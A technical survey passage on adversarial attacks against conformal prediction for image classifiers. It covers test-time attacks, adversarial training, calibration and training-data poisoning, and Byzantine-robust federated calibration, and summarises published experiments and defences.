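Cresswell notes that the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which an attack can break, and that an attacker can either remove the true label from the set or keep coverage intact and enlarge the sets. Ordinary classifiers also depend on new images resembling the old ones, but conformal prediction comes with a stated guarantee, which may lead users to rely on the sets after it has stopped applying. Some guarantees are still possible when exchangeability is broken. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025)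 derives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance of its target despite an attack.

Because of the threshold, some changes in the model's probabilities alter the prediction set while others have no effect, as the underconfidence example shows. The set is more sensitive when many labels score close to q̂, which is a particular problem for APS with many labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels and a threshold of 0.95, lowering the top probability from 0.90 to 0.80 enlarges the set from about 500 labels to about 750.

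Set size isn't guaranteed, but it is easy to monitor because measuring it doesn't require true labels. A large attack would probably show up quickly, but a selective one might not. If a system processes 10,000 images with an average of two labels per set, enlarging 20 of the sets from two labels to ten raises the average by only 0.016. Even a clear increase doesn't prove an attack, since fog or a new camera can have the same effect.

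Coverage checks cannot detect an attack that only adds labels to prediction sets, because adding labels never lowers coverage. They can detect the removal of true labels, but only once someone has labelled enough of the new images. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that accuracy checks would expose an ordinary attack on a lender's classifier but miss their attack on its uncertainty estimates. This advantage matters only if the lender checks accuracy on recent loans, which can be difficult when it takes years to learn who repaid.

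The evidence that people act on set size is fairly good. In the trials described earlier, short sets helped people more than long ones. A referral rule uses set size directly. If a hospital refers scans whose sets have several labels, and 7% of 1,000 scans do, reviewers get 70 scans. An attacker who adds a label to 100 single-label sets more than doubles their work. An attacker can also shrink a misclassified scan's set to one label, which keeps the error from reaching a reviewer.

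A more serious objection is that the attacker needs access. Someone who submits their own photograph to a service can alter it first, but altering hospital scans requires getting into the hospital's systems. The strongest results also assume that the attacker knows the network or can query it repeatedly, which a service can limit. When Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence attacks on a Vision Transformer and applied them to a ResNet, the ECE rose from 5.1% to between 10% and 20%, far less than under a direct attack. The hospital, crowd and loan scenarios are hypothetical. The experiments, which used public image collections, show that such attacks can work but don't measure how often anyone attempts them.

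An attacker with enough access can often change the predicted label as well as the uncertainty, and changing the label usually does more direct harm. Attacking only the uncertainty makes sense when the aim is to overload reviewers, when someone monitors accuracy, or when the classifier is already wrong and the attacker wants to keep the image from being checked. It can also require smaller perturbations than changing the label. An attacker can also avoid review by changing the label while keeping uncertainty low, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did. Attacks on prediction sets add to the threat from ordinary adversarial attacks, and a defence that protects only the sets would leave the predicted label open to attack.

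## Attacks that alter the test image, and training against them

An attack designed only to make a classifier predict the wrong label also damages its prediction sets, in a way that depends on the calibration images. If those images are clean, the sets tend to miss the true label. If the defender has attacked them in the same way as the test images, the sets keep their coverage but grow, sometimes until they contain nearly every label.

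### Attacks that aim only at a wrong label

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to test conformal prediction against attacks as strong as those researchers normally use on classifiers. Earlier work on CIFAR images had used an L₂ budget of 0.125, a quarter of the usual 0.5. Liu and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with 100 steps of PGD, changing each colour value in the images by at most 8/255. They then applied APS and RAPS with a coverage target of 90%.

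Attacking both the calibration images and the test images kept them exchangeable, so coverage held, but the prediction sets became almost useless. Their average size rose from 1.03 labels on clean images to close to 10 on attacked images for CIFAR-10, and from 2.39 to close to 100 for CIFAR-100. These datasets have 10 and 100 classes in total.

The sets grow this much because the attack gives nearly all the probability to a wrong label. If that label has a probability of 0.999, the true label's APS score is at least 0.999. The true label often ranks near the bottom of the remaining labels, so the sets have to include almost all of them to contain it for 90% of images.

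A defender who calibrated on clean images would keep the old, low threshold. On CIFAR-10 the sets would then hold about one label, usually the wrong one the attacker promoted, so coverage would probably fall sharply while the small sets suggested low uncertainty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their setup assumes the defender knows the attack.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that give a low loss on the worst image an attacker can produce within the budget:

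min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, X + δ, Y) ]

Each training step attacks a batch of images using the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. Two well-known refinements are TRADES, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and MART, which gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong.

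Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on four datasets, using APS and a ResNet-50 that had already gone through adversarial training on other images. They tested them with AutoAttack, a standard suite that runs several attacks in turn, and again attacked the calibration images too. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly:

| Images (number of classes) | Basic: robust accuracy | Basic: set size | TRADES: robust accuracy | TRADES: set size | MART: robust accuracy | MART: set size |
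|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 47.8% | 2.54 | 50.5% | 2.49 | 48.7% | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 24.9% | 14.3 | 26.3% | 12.2 | 27.4% | 15.3 |
| Caltech-256 (257) | 43.4% | 23.7 | 43.7% | 22.8 | 44.6% | 28.9 |
| CUB-200, birds (200) | 23.3% | 17.8 | 22.3% | 22.3 | 24.0% | 25.0 |

All three methods give far smaller sets than ordinary training does under attack. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the refinements raise robust accuracy but often enlarge the sets. This is true of MART on all four datasets. TRADES enlarged the sets only for the birds, where its robust accuracy was also lower than that of basic adversarial training. Part of MART's increase comes from its coverage, which was 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points higher than that of the basic method. (All the methods exceeded the 90% target in this test.)

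Higher accuracy does not always mean smaller prediction sets, because accuracy only counts the images whose true label ranks first. At a robust accuracy of 25%, the average set size depends mostly on the other 75% of images and how far down the ranking their true labels are. It also depends on how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. On attacked images, TRADES and MART produced higher-entropy distributions than basic adversarial training did.

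Liu and colleagues propose two changes to adversarial training, which they call uncertainty-reducing. One adds 0.3 times the entropy of the output to the loss, so that the network learns to concentrate its probabilities. The other multiplies each image's loss by a weight that depends on the rank of the true label:

weight = 1 + the density of a Beta distribution at (rank − 1)/K

With 100 labels and one of their settings, an image whose true label ranks first has a weight of 1. The weight jumps to almost 5 for the next few ranks and falls to about 1.4 by rank 50. Training therefore emphasizes images the network nearly gets right over those whose true label ranks far down. A weight that kept rising with the rank produced larger sets under attack than basic adversarial training did (27.2 labels against 23.8 on CIFAR-100), although Jia and colleagues obtained smaller sets from such a weight in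 training without attacks.

Under AutoAttack, the best variant for each dataset reduced the average set from 14.3 to 11.6 labels on CIFAR-100, from 23.7 to 18.5 on Caltech-256, from 17.8 to 16.5 on the bird dataset and from 2.54 to 2.45 on CIFAR-10. Coverage also fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, which explains some of the reduction. However, on three datasets the sets were smaller over a wide range of coverage levels, so lower coverage does not explain all of the improvement there. The smaller sets came with lower accuracy for the top label. Against an attack that maximizes entropy, the best variant reduced the average set on CIFAR-100 by less, from 23.8 labels to 21.8.

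The supporting theorem bounds the expected set size by a weighted sum of the average losses at each rank. The bound appears to be very loose. A label at rank k has a probability of at most 1/k, so its loss is at least log k. If the weights are the values of the Beta density and every rank occurs, then with 100 labels the sum is at least about 250, but a set can contain at most 100 labels.

The choice of attack affected set size more than the choice of training method. On CIFAR-100, with the same basic adversarial training, prediction sets averaged 14.3 labels under AutoAttack and 23.8 under 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack is the harder test of accuracy, but it stops altering an image once the classifier mislabels it. This probably leaves the true label near the top of the ranking, so the set can stay smaller.

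### An attack aimed at set size

An attacker who wants large sets has no useful gradient to follow, because set size changes only in jumps. Conformal training has the same problem. The attacker also usually doesn't know the threshold, which depends on the defender's error rate α and calibration images.

OPSA, short for "optimal size attack", addresses both problems. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* introduces it for sets that contain every label whose output f_k is at least τ. (Here a higher output means a better fit.) Like conformal training, it replaces the count with the soft set size, which in this notation is

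Σ_k σ((f_k − τ) / T)

where σ is the logistic function and T controls the smoothing. It then puts the true label's own output f_y in place of τ. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes

Σ_k σ((f_k − f_y) / T)

As T approaches zero, this sum becomes the number of labels ranked above the true one, plus one half for the true label. OPSA therefore pushes the true label as far down the ranking as it can. The attacker must know the true label but doesn't need to know α, because a set built with a single threshold can contain the true label only if it also contains every label ranked above it.

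Ordinary PGD maximizes −log p(y), which equals log Σ_k exp(f_k − f_y), so both attacks use the same differences between outputs. The exponential grows without limit, whereas the logistic function levels off at one. Suppose there are four labels, and an attacker can either raise one wrong label 5 units above the true one, with the other two 5 units below it, or raise all three wrong labels by 1 unit above it:

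| Result of the attack | PGD's objective | OPSA's objective (T = 1) | Smallest set with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong label far above the true one | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Three wrong labels slightly above it | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4 |

PGD prefers the first result and OPSA the second, which forces the defender to return twice as many labels.

The experiments used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and α = 0.1, with attacked calibration images as before. The researchers tested networks trained with existing methods and with their own defence, OPSA-AT, a form of conformal training on attacked images. OPSA-AT splits each batch in two, uses one part to set a threshold, and attacks the other part with OPSA. The network then learns to include each attacked image's true label in the prediction set and exclude the other labels.

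The table gives average set sizes. Square is a black-box attack with 1,000 queries per image, and APGD is a version of PGD with automatic step sizes:

| Images | Training | No attack | Square | APGD | PGD, 10 steps | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1.51 | 2.16 | 2.64 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 1.29 | 3.10 | 3.94 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 1.90 | 2.32 | 3.24 | 3.11 |
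| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 8.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 8.7 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | OPSA-AT | 8.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| mini-ImageNet | TRADES | 10.9 | 21.6 | 25.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| mini-ImageNet | MART | 11.3 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| mini-ImageNet | OPSA-AT | 17.0 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

OPSA produced the largest sets on every network trained with TRADES or MART, but its lead over PGD was only 0.6% to 4% across four standard training methods and three datasets. Other attacks produced larger sets in a few cases, including against OPSA-AT on both CIFAR datasets. The large gaps separate OPSA and PGD from Square and APGD, which again suggests that attacks designed to reduce accuracy can understate the harm to prediction sets.

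OPSA doesn't try to preserve the predicted label. The TRADES network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.8% to 51.6% under OPSA, nearly as far as under PGD (50.8%). Someone monitoring accuracy would notice this attack as easily as an ordinary one. These experiments therefore don't show how much an attacker could enlarge the sets without changing the top label.

OPSA-AT was clearly the best defence tested on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it matched TRADES under OPSA but was worse under the other three attacks in the table. On mini-ImageNet it gave smaller sets than MART against the strongest attacks but larger ones on clean images. It also trained more slowly, taking 1,642 seconds for 100 batches on CIFAR-10, compared with 655 for training with PGD and 321 for TRADES.

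Some of the networks in the comparison were weak. The network trained with PGD classified only 48.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the one that Liu and colleagues trained in much the same way reached 89.8%. Their basic adversarial training also gave smaller sets under PGD on CIFAR-100 (23.8 labels) than any method in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. The comparison is rough because the networks and scores differ, but starting from an adversarially pretrained network may help more than training with a specialized attack.

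### Calibrating on attacked images

In the experiments so far, the defender knew the attack's exact strength. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* studies what happens when the defender calibrates with one attack strength, ε_cal, and the attacker uses another, ε_test.

For small perturbations, the effect is easy to work out with LAC. An attack of strength ε lowers the true label's probability by about ε times c, where c measures how steeply the probability changes with the image. Attacking the calibration images therefore lowers the probability that a label needs to enter the set by about c · ε_cal. If g is the density of true-label probabilities near that cutoff, then

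coverage ≈ 1 − α + g · c · (ε_cal − ε_test)

Coverage is on target when the two strengths match, too high when the attack is weaker than expected, and too low when it is stronger. A defender who can tolerate an error of β in the coverage is therefore safe for a range of attack strengths around ε_cal. A larger ε_cal moves the range upwards. (The published formula counts the difference between the two strengths twice, which changes the width of the range but not the conclusion.)

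The researchers tested this with a Vision Transformer and a ResNet, using FGSM, the single-step attack, for training, calibration and testing. For a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 4/255, calibration at 8/255 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. Calibration at 16/255 did the same for attacks from 14/255 to 20/255. Under a test attack of 10/255, calibrating at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raised coverage from 89.4% to 93.7%, with a fairly small increase in the average set size, from 4.4 to 5.3 labels.

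However, the pattern broke down with stronger training. The table shows results for the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with calibration at 8/255:

| Strength of training attack | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, test attack 8/255 | Coverage, test attack 14/255 | Set size, test attack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
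| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

In the last two rows, coverage falls to about 70% as the attack gets weaker, so preparing for the strongest expected attack is not always the cautious choice.

A likely explanation is label leaking, a known failure of single-step adversarial training. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on many such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them. A weaker attack then gives the network less information about the label. The tiny sets support this explanation, because an average of 1.11 labels with 90% coverage means that the top label was usually right under attack. By comparison, the networks of Liu and colleagues were right for only about half of the CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack. A multi-step attack might well defeat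 the FGSM-trained networks, but the experiments didn't include one.

### Larger or smaller sets after adversarial training

Liu and colleagues report that versions of adversarial training often enlarge the sets, whereas the later experiments with FGSM lead to the conclusion that adversarial training shrinks them. The two findings have different baselines. The first compares TRADES and MART with basic adversarial training, and the second compares adversarial training with ordinary training on clean images. Both concern attacked test images and attacked calibration images. The table gives average set sizes for a budget of 8/255:

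| Change in training | Test images and attack | Change in set size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial | CIFAR-100, PGD | Close to 100 → 23.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Ordinary to adversarial | CIFAR-100, FGSM | 70.5 → 4.9 | *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* |
| Ordinary to adversarial | TinyImageNet, FGSM | 160 → 178 | *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* |
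| Basic adversarial to TRADES | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 14.3 → 12.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| Basic adversarial to MART | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 14.3 → 15.3 | Liu and colleagues |

On CIFAR-100, both groups found that adversarial training makes sets much smaller under attack. But on TinyImageNet, training at 8/255 enlarged the sets. Training at 4/255 or 12/255 reduced them to about 136 of the 200 labels, which would still be of little use.

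The theoretical argument that adversarial training shrinks prediction sets assumes that the probability not given to the true label spreads over the wrong labels without favouring any of them. Attacks tend to promote particular wrong labels, so the argument is inconclusive.

Training for robustness can reduce accuracy on clean test images. The ordinarily trained network of Liu and colleagues returned an average of 2.39 labels for clean CIFAR-100 images, while the TRADES and MART networks in the OPSA experiments returned almost nine. The networks and scores differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap adversarial training caused. But someone who rarely faces an attack should compare set sizes on clean images before adopting adversarial training.

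### Preparing for a list of attacks

A defender may know which attacks are plausible without knowing which one to expect. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, propose attacking the calibration images with each attack on a list, computing a threshold for each, and using the largest. Coverage is then at least 1 − α under any listed attack, because the chosen threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for that attack.

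They tested this on small medical images, including abdominal CT scans with 11 organ labels. The list consisted of FGSM, PGD, SPSA (which estimates gradients from the network's outputs), the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for the smallest change that alters the label), and no attack at all. They trained one network on clean images and three on images attacked with FGSM, PGD or SPSA. With APS and the largest threshold, the average set sizes on the CT scans were:

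| Training images | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Carlini–Wagner | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 5.01 |
| FGSM | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| PGD | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| SPSA | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.34 |

For the network trained on clean images, preparing for every attack raised the average set size on unattacked scans from 1.27 labels with the ordinary threshold to 5.01. The adversarially trained networks' sets grew very little. The network trained on PGD averaged 1.57 labels per set under PGD, compared with 1.43 when the defender knew that PGD was coming.

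Luo and colleagues then treat the choice of network as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an attack to make the average prediction set as large as possible, and the defender picks a network to make it as small as possible. Either side may also choose at random, with fixed probabilities. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the table above, for example, PGD gives the largest sets for all three adversarially trained networks, and the network trained on FGSM has the smallest sets under PGD. Neither the attacker nor the defender gains by switching, so the defender should always use that network. PGD's advantage is tiny, though, since switching to FGSM would shrink the sets by only 0.01 labels. Luo and colleagues report that the best strategy in their games was also often a single robust network.

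The evidence for the defence is weaker than these small sets suggest. In the paper's formulation, the attacker computes the perturbations on the network trained on clean images, not the defended one. An attacker with access to the defended network could probably do more damage. With a different score, designed for verified robustness, the three adversarially trained networks also covered only 79.5% to 89.7% of the test images. The theorem guarantees at least 90%, so one of its conditions must have failed.

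The guarantee also assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every image. Suppose two attacks each leave the true label out of the set for a different 10% of images. Coverage is 90% under either attack alone, but it falls to 80% if the attacker chooses whichever attack is more damaging for each image.

An attack that isn't on the list can do more damage, and the other defences have the same weakness. Adversarial training makes the attacks used in training less effective, and calibrating on attacked images restores coverage for attacks like those the defender simulated, but neither rules out a stronger attack within the same budget. For example, a threshold calibrated on AutoAttack images may be too low for PGD, which needed much larger sets on the same kind of network. Guaranteeing coverage against every change within a budget requires a proven limit on how far any such change can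 move the scores.

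## Attacks that alter the training or calibration data

An attacker who can't reach the test images may still be able to add or change examples in the labelled data used to train or calibrate the classifier. If the attacker poisons only the training data, the coverage guarantee still holds, but images the attacker chooses can get misleading prediction sets. If the attacker poisons the calibration data, the threshold moves and coverage can fail.

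### Why coverage survives poisoned training data

The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, even a poisoned one, as long as the calibration images are exchangeable with the new ones. Poisoning may worsen the network's scores, but it does so for calibration and new images alike, so calibration raises the threshold and the prediction sets get larger. However, coverage is guaranteed only on average across images, so an attacker can still remove the true label from the sets of a few chosen images.

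The protection also depends on the attacker being unable to see or alter the calibration data. Scholten and Günnemann point out that someone who knows the calibration images could manipulate training so that the classifier does better on them than on new images, which would make the threshold too low. If developers randomly split a single pool of labelled images into training and calibration sets, an attacker who poisons 2% of the pool also poisons about 2% of the calibration set. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled image for both training and calibration, so there is no separate clean set to rely on.

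### One false label among ten

To see how calibration poisoning works, suppose ten calibration images have LAC scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Since 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 rounds up to 9, the threshold is the 9th smallest score, 0.75. The earlier image with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.12 for fox then gets the set {cat, dog}.

Now an attacker changes one calibration label and leaves the images alone. The classifier gave the true label of the last image a probability of only 0.10, hence the score of 0.90. If the attacker replaces that label with the classifier's own top choice, which has a probability of 0.85, the score drops to 0.15. To push the threshold up instead, the attacker gives the first image a label with a probability of 0.01, which raises its score from 0.05 to 0.99. The coverage figures are averages for an attacker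 who does the same to every calibration set:

| Calibration labels | Threshold | Coverage | Set for the cat image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.75 | 9/11 = 81.8% | Cat, dog |
| Hard image relabelled with the top choice | 0.60 | 8/11 = 72.7% | Cat |
| Easy image relabelled implausibly | 0.90 | 10/11 = 90.9% | Cat, dog, fox |

Each altered calibration score can move the threshold by at most one rank among the clean scores. An attacker who alters m of n scores can therefore lower average coverage to (k − m)/(n + 1) at worst, where k is the threshold's usual rank. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, altering 50 scores can lower coverage from 90% to 85%.

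Inflating the sets can have a much larger effect. Suppose α = 0.1 and the attacker gives 100 of the 1,000 calibration images labels that the classifier considers nearly impossible. Only 900 genuine scores remain, and the threshold is the 901st smallest score, so it now comes from a mislabelled image and is close to the maximum. Almost every label then enters every set. As with random labelling mistakes, corrupting a share of about α of the calibration labels is enough to make the method useless.

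### Poisoning aimed at chosen images

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, attacked the training data to change the prediction sets of particular images. Their attacker can add a limited number of examples to the training data and has a similar dataset on which to train a substitute network, but doesn't know the victim's network or training images and can't alter test images. They also considered a stronger attacker who knows the training data and the architecture.

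One version of the attack widens the sets of the target images and the other narrows them. To stay hidden, the attack also tries to keep the predicted labels correct and the true labels inside the sets. For target images x_v, the widening attack looks for poisoned examples P that

maximize Σ_v |C(x_v; θ(P))|, where θ(P) are the weights that minimize the training loss on the clean examples plus P,

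with extra terms for staying hidden. This is a two-level optimization problem, because the attacker chooses P but the victim's training chooses the weights. To find out how well a candidate P works, the attacker would have to train a network on it, recompute the threshold, and look at the resulting sets. Improving P step by step would require a new training run at each step.

Li and colleagues avoid retraining the model by using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how the trained weights would shift if certain training images were replaced. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images until the estimated shift is in the direction that most changes the targets' prediction sets. Like conformal training, the attack replaces set size with a smooth quantity, here a penalty on the differences between the targets' scores and the calibration scores. The attacker also designs the poison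 for the nearby weights where the poison works least well, so that it will still work if the victim's training turns out differently. This step added only one or two percentage points to the reduction in set size.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with several small convolutional networks and a coverage target of 90%. The researchers poisoned between 0.5% and 8% of the training examples, perturbing them by at most 16/255, and tested each poison on eight newly trained networks. With 2% poisoned, the targets' LAC sets on CIFAR-10 shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to about 1.04, and their RAPS sets by 54%, from 2.84 labels to about 1.3. On Tiny-ImageNet, the widening attack enlarged the targets' sets more than random noise did.

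When random noise replaced the computed changes, the CIFAR-10 sets shrank by less than 32%. Some shrinkage may happen without any attack, because the targets started with larger sets than CIFAR-10 images usually get, and a newly trained network may produce smaller sets for some of them.

The influence estimates made the attack fairly fast. At a 2% poisoning rate, the simpler version took 19 minutes and shrank the LAC sets by 46%. A more exact version shrank them by 48% but took over six hours, while MetaPoison, an existing method that the researchers adapted for comparison, shrank them by 38% and took over eight hours. The theory behind the estimates assumes a locally convex training loss, which deep networks don't generally have, so the tests on newly trained networks are better evidence that the attack works.

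Li and colleagues then tried three existing defences against poisoning. MaxUp trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image, adversarial poisoning trains on examples that the defender has poisoned, and EPIC removes training examples with suspicious gradients. The table shows how much the narrowing attack still reduced set size on CIFAR-10, with 2% of the examples poisoned. RSCP is a conformal method designed to withstand changes to the test image:

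| Defence | LAC | APS | RAPS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 47% | 54% | 49% |
| MaxUp | 34% | 32% | 49% | 26% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 39% | 28% | 41% | 24% |
| EPIC | 38% | 33% | 42% | 38% |

The paper calls these defences ineffective, which is a little harsh. They reduced the attack's effect by between a tenth and a half, depending on the score, but none came close to stopping it.

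The harm done by the narrowing attack is less clear. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, predicted labels mostly stayed the same and coverage stayed close to that of the clean model. A set that shrinks from two labels to the correct one is more useful, even if the added certainty is unjustified. The attack becomes dangerous when the remaining label is wrong, and Li and colleagues say that a variant could remove specific labels whether or not they are correct. The widening attack fits their medical example more directly, since a doctor would have to check images that the classifier could have handled.

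### Limiting each example to one vote

Scholten and Günnemann's defence, which they call reliable prediction sets, limits how much any single example can influence the result. For the training data it works as follows:

1. Divide the training images into separate parts, assigning each image by a hash, here the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. For a new image x, let every classifier vote for one label, and let π_y(x) be the share of votes for label y.
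4. Use the score s(x, y) = 1 − exp(π_y(x)) / (exp(π₁(x)) + … + exp(π_K(x))).

The hash depends only on the image, so inserting or deleting one example doesn't move the others to different parts. The classifiers share nothing, and even the averages used to normalize the colours are computed separately for each part. One inserted, deleted or relabelled example therefore affects one classifier, which has one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers give cat 70 votes, dog 25 and fox 5. Three poisoned examples can change at most three votes, however extreme the examples are, so dog will still have between 22 and 28.

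The same three classifiers also vote on the calibration images, so an attack can change the threshold too. Scholten and Günnemann compute the worst case for both the votes and the threshold. They certify a set as coverage reliable if its label with the fewest votes would still meet the strictest threshold the attacker could cause, even after losing as many votes as the attacker can take away.

The calibration data are split in a similar way. Each part yields its own threshold and prediction set, and a label enters the final set only if enough of these sets contain it. The required number follows from the binomial distribution and is 18 for 22 parts and α = 0.1.

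A label must be in at least 18 of the 22 sets to win the vote. Four poisoned calibration examples therefore can't remove a label that is in all 22. Adding a label that is in only two sets would take more than 15 poisoned examples, since 15 would bring it to at most 17. The method therefore protects much better against inflation than against the removal of labels.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1. The last column gives the share of test images whose sets are guaranteed not to lose any label:

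| Poisoned data | Training parts | Calibration parts | Coverage, clean data | Mean set size | Changed examples | Guaranteed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | Over 93% |
| Training | 100 | 1 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | Over 34% |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 92% | 3.41 | 3 of each | Over 31% |

Over 87% of the sets were still guaranteed against inflation by calibration poisoning with 15 changed examples. The 93% in the first row slightly overstates robustness. The average set size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets were empty, and an attack can't remove a label from an empty set.

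The guarantee against training poisoning covers very little tampering. Altering an image counts as two changes, so four changes amount to two altered images out of 50,000. The smallest attack by Li and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training examples, which is more than 200 images. The defence might still weaken such an attack in practice, but it doesn't guarantee protection against it.

The proof that the calibration vote preserves 90% coverage on clean data also has a gap. It treats the 22 sets as independent, but they are all built for the same test image and tend to miss the true label together when that image is hard. Since every part scores images the same way, the vote amounts to using the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds. With 45 images per part, and assuming independent draws and no ties, this gives an average coverage of about 88%. The experiment measured 90.2%, so the shortfall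 didn't appear there.

Training 100 small classifiers took 2.4 hours in total, slightly less than the 2.6 hours for one classifier on all the data. But every new image must pass through all 100 networks, and each network was trained on only about 500 images, which explains the larger sets. The approach worked poorly on CIFAR-100. With ten training parts, each classifier was right about 30% of the time, compared with at least 70% for one trained on all the data, and the average set had more than 42 labels. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet reduced the average to 18 labels with 100 parts, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data. Dividing only the calibration data produced much smaller sets, averaging below four labels on CIFAR-100 for up to 26 parts.

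Other guarantees against calibration poisoning apply to average coverage, not to individual prediction sets. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* gives such guarantees for altered images and labels, but Scholten and Günnemann note that these do not extend to inserted or deleted examples.

### Calibration shared among several parties

Several hospitals may want to calibrate a shared classifier without exchanging patient data. In federated conformal prediction, each party computes the scores of its own calibration images and sends a summary to a central server, which combines the summaries into one threshold. A malicious party can attack this process by reporting false scores, without poisoning any images.

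Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, tested this with 40% of the parties malicious and a coverage target of 90%. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who may behave arbitrarily.) The malicious parties reported the lowest possible scores, the highest possible scores, or scores with random noise added. Each cell gives coverage and mean set size, and PathMNIST is a collection of tissue images with nine classes:

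| Images | False reports | Ordinary method | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest scores | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest scores | 100%, 10 | 89.2%, 2.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 97.0%, 3.86 | 92.1%, 2.62 |
| PathMNIST | Lowest scores | 83.7%, 1.06 | 90.0%, 1.36 |
| PathMNIST | Highest scores | 100%, 9 | 90.0%, 1.34 |
| PathMNIST | Noise | 100%, 6.94 | 92.6%, 1.59 |

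The first two attacks have the effects expected from the ranks of the scores. If 40% of all scores are false and as low as possible, the threshold needs to exceed only another 50% of the total to reach 90%. That 50% is five sixths of the genuine scores, so coverage is about 83%. If the false 40% are as high as possible, the threshold is at the maximum and every set contains all the labels.

In the defence, Rob-FCP, each party sends the server a histogram of its scores, and the server compares the histograms. For example, if six of ten parties are honest, the server computes each party's average distance to the five most similar histograms and keeps the six parties with the smallest averages. A false report that differs a lot from the honest ones is likely to be excluded, while one that resembles them can shift the threshold only a little. The method requires an honest majority. If the server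 doesn't know how many parties are malicious, it can estimate the number from how similar the histograms are.

Honest hospitals can have different histograms too, because their patients differ. When the researchers varied how unevenly the classes were spread among the parties, coverage under the lowest-score attack stayed between 88.7% and 91.3%. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker in this situation. It subtracts several terms from the target coverage, including

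N_m · σ / (n_b · (1 − τ))

where N_m is the malicious parties' total number of images, n_b the number held by the smallest honest party, τ the ratio of malicious to honest parties, and σ the largest difference between two honest parties' score distributions. With ten equally large parties, four of them malicious, this term is 12σ. A difference of only 0.01 then costs 12 percentage points. Kang and colleagues say that coverage approaches its target as the honest parties' data grow, but this term doesn't shrink if the malicious parties' data grow at the same rate.

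*Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) and *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) continue research on this problem. The first concerns prediction intervals for numbers. In that paper, a "coverage attack" widens the intervals, whereas Kang and colleagues use the term for an attack that lowers coverage, because the attacks do not have standard names.

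### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can later switch on with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Most backdoors change the predicted label, but a backdoor could instead change only the uncertainty.

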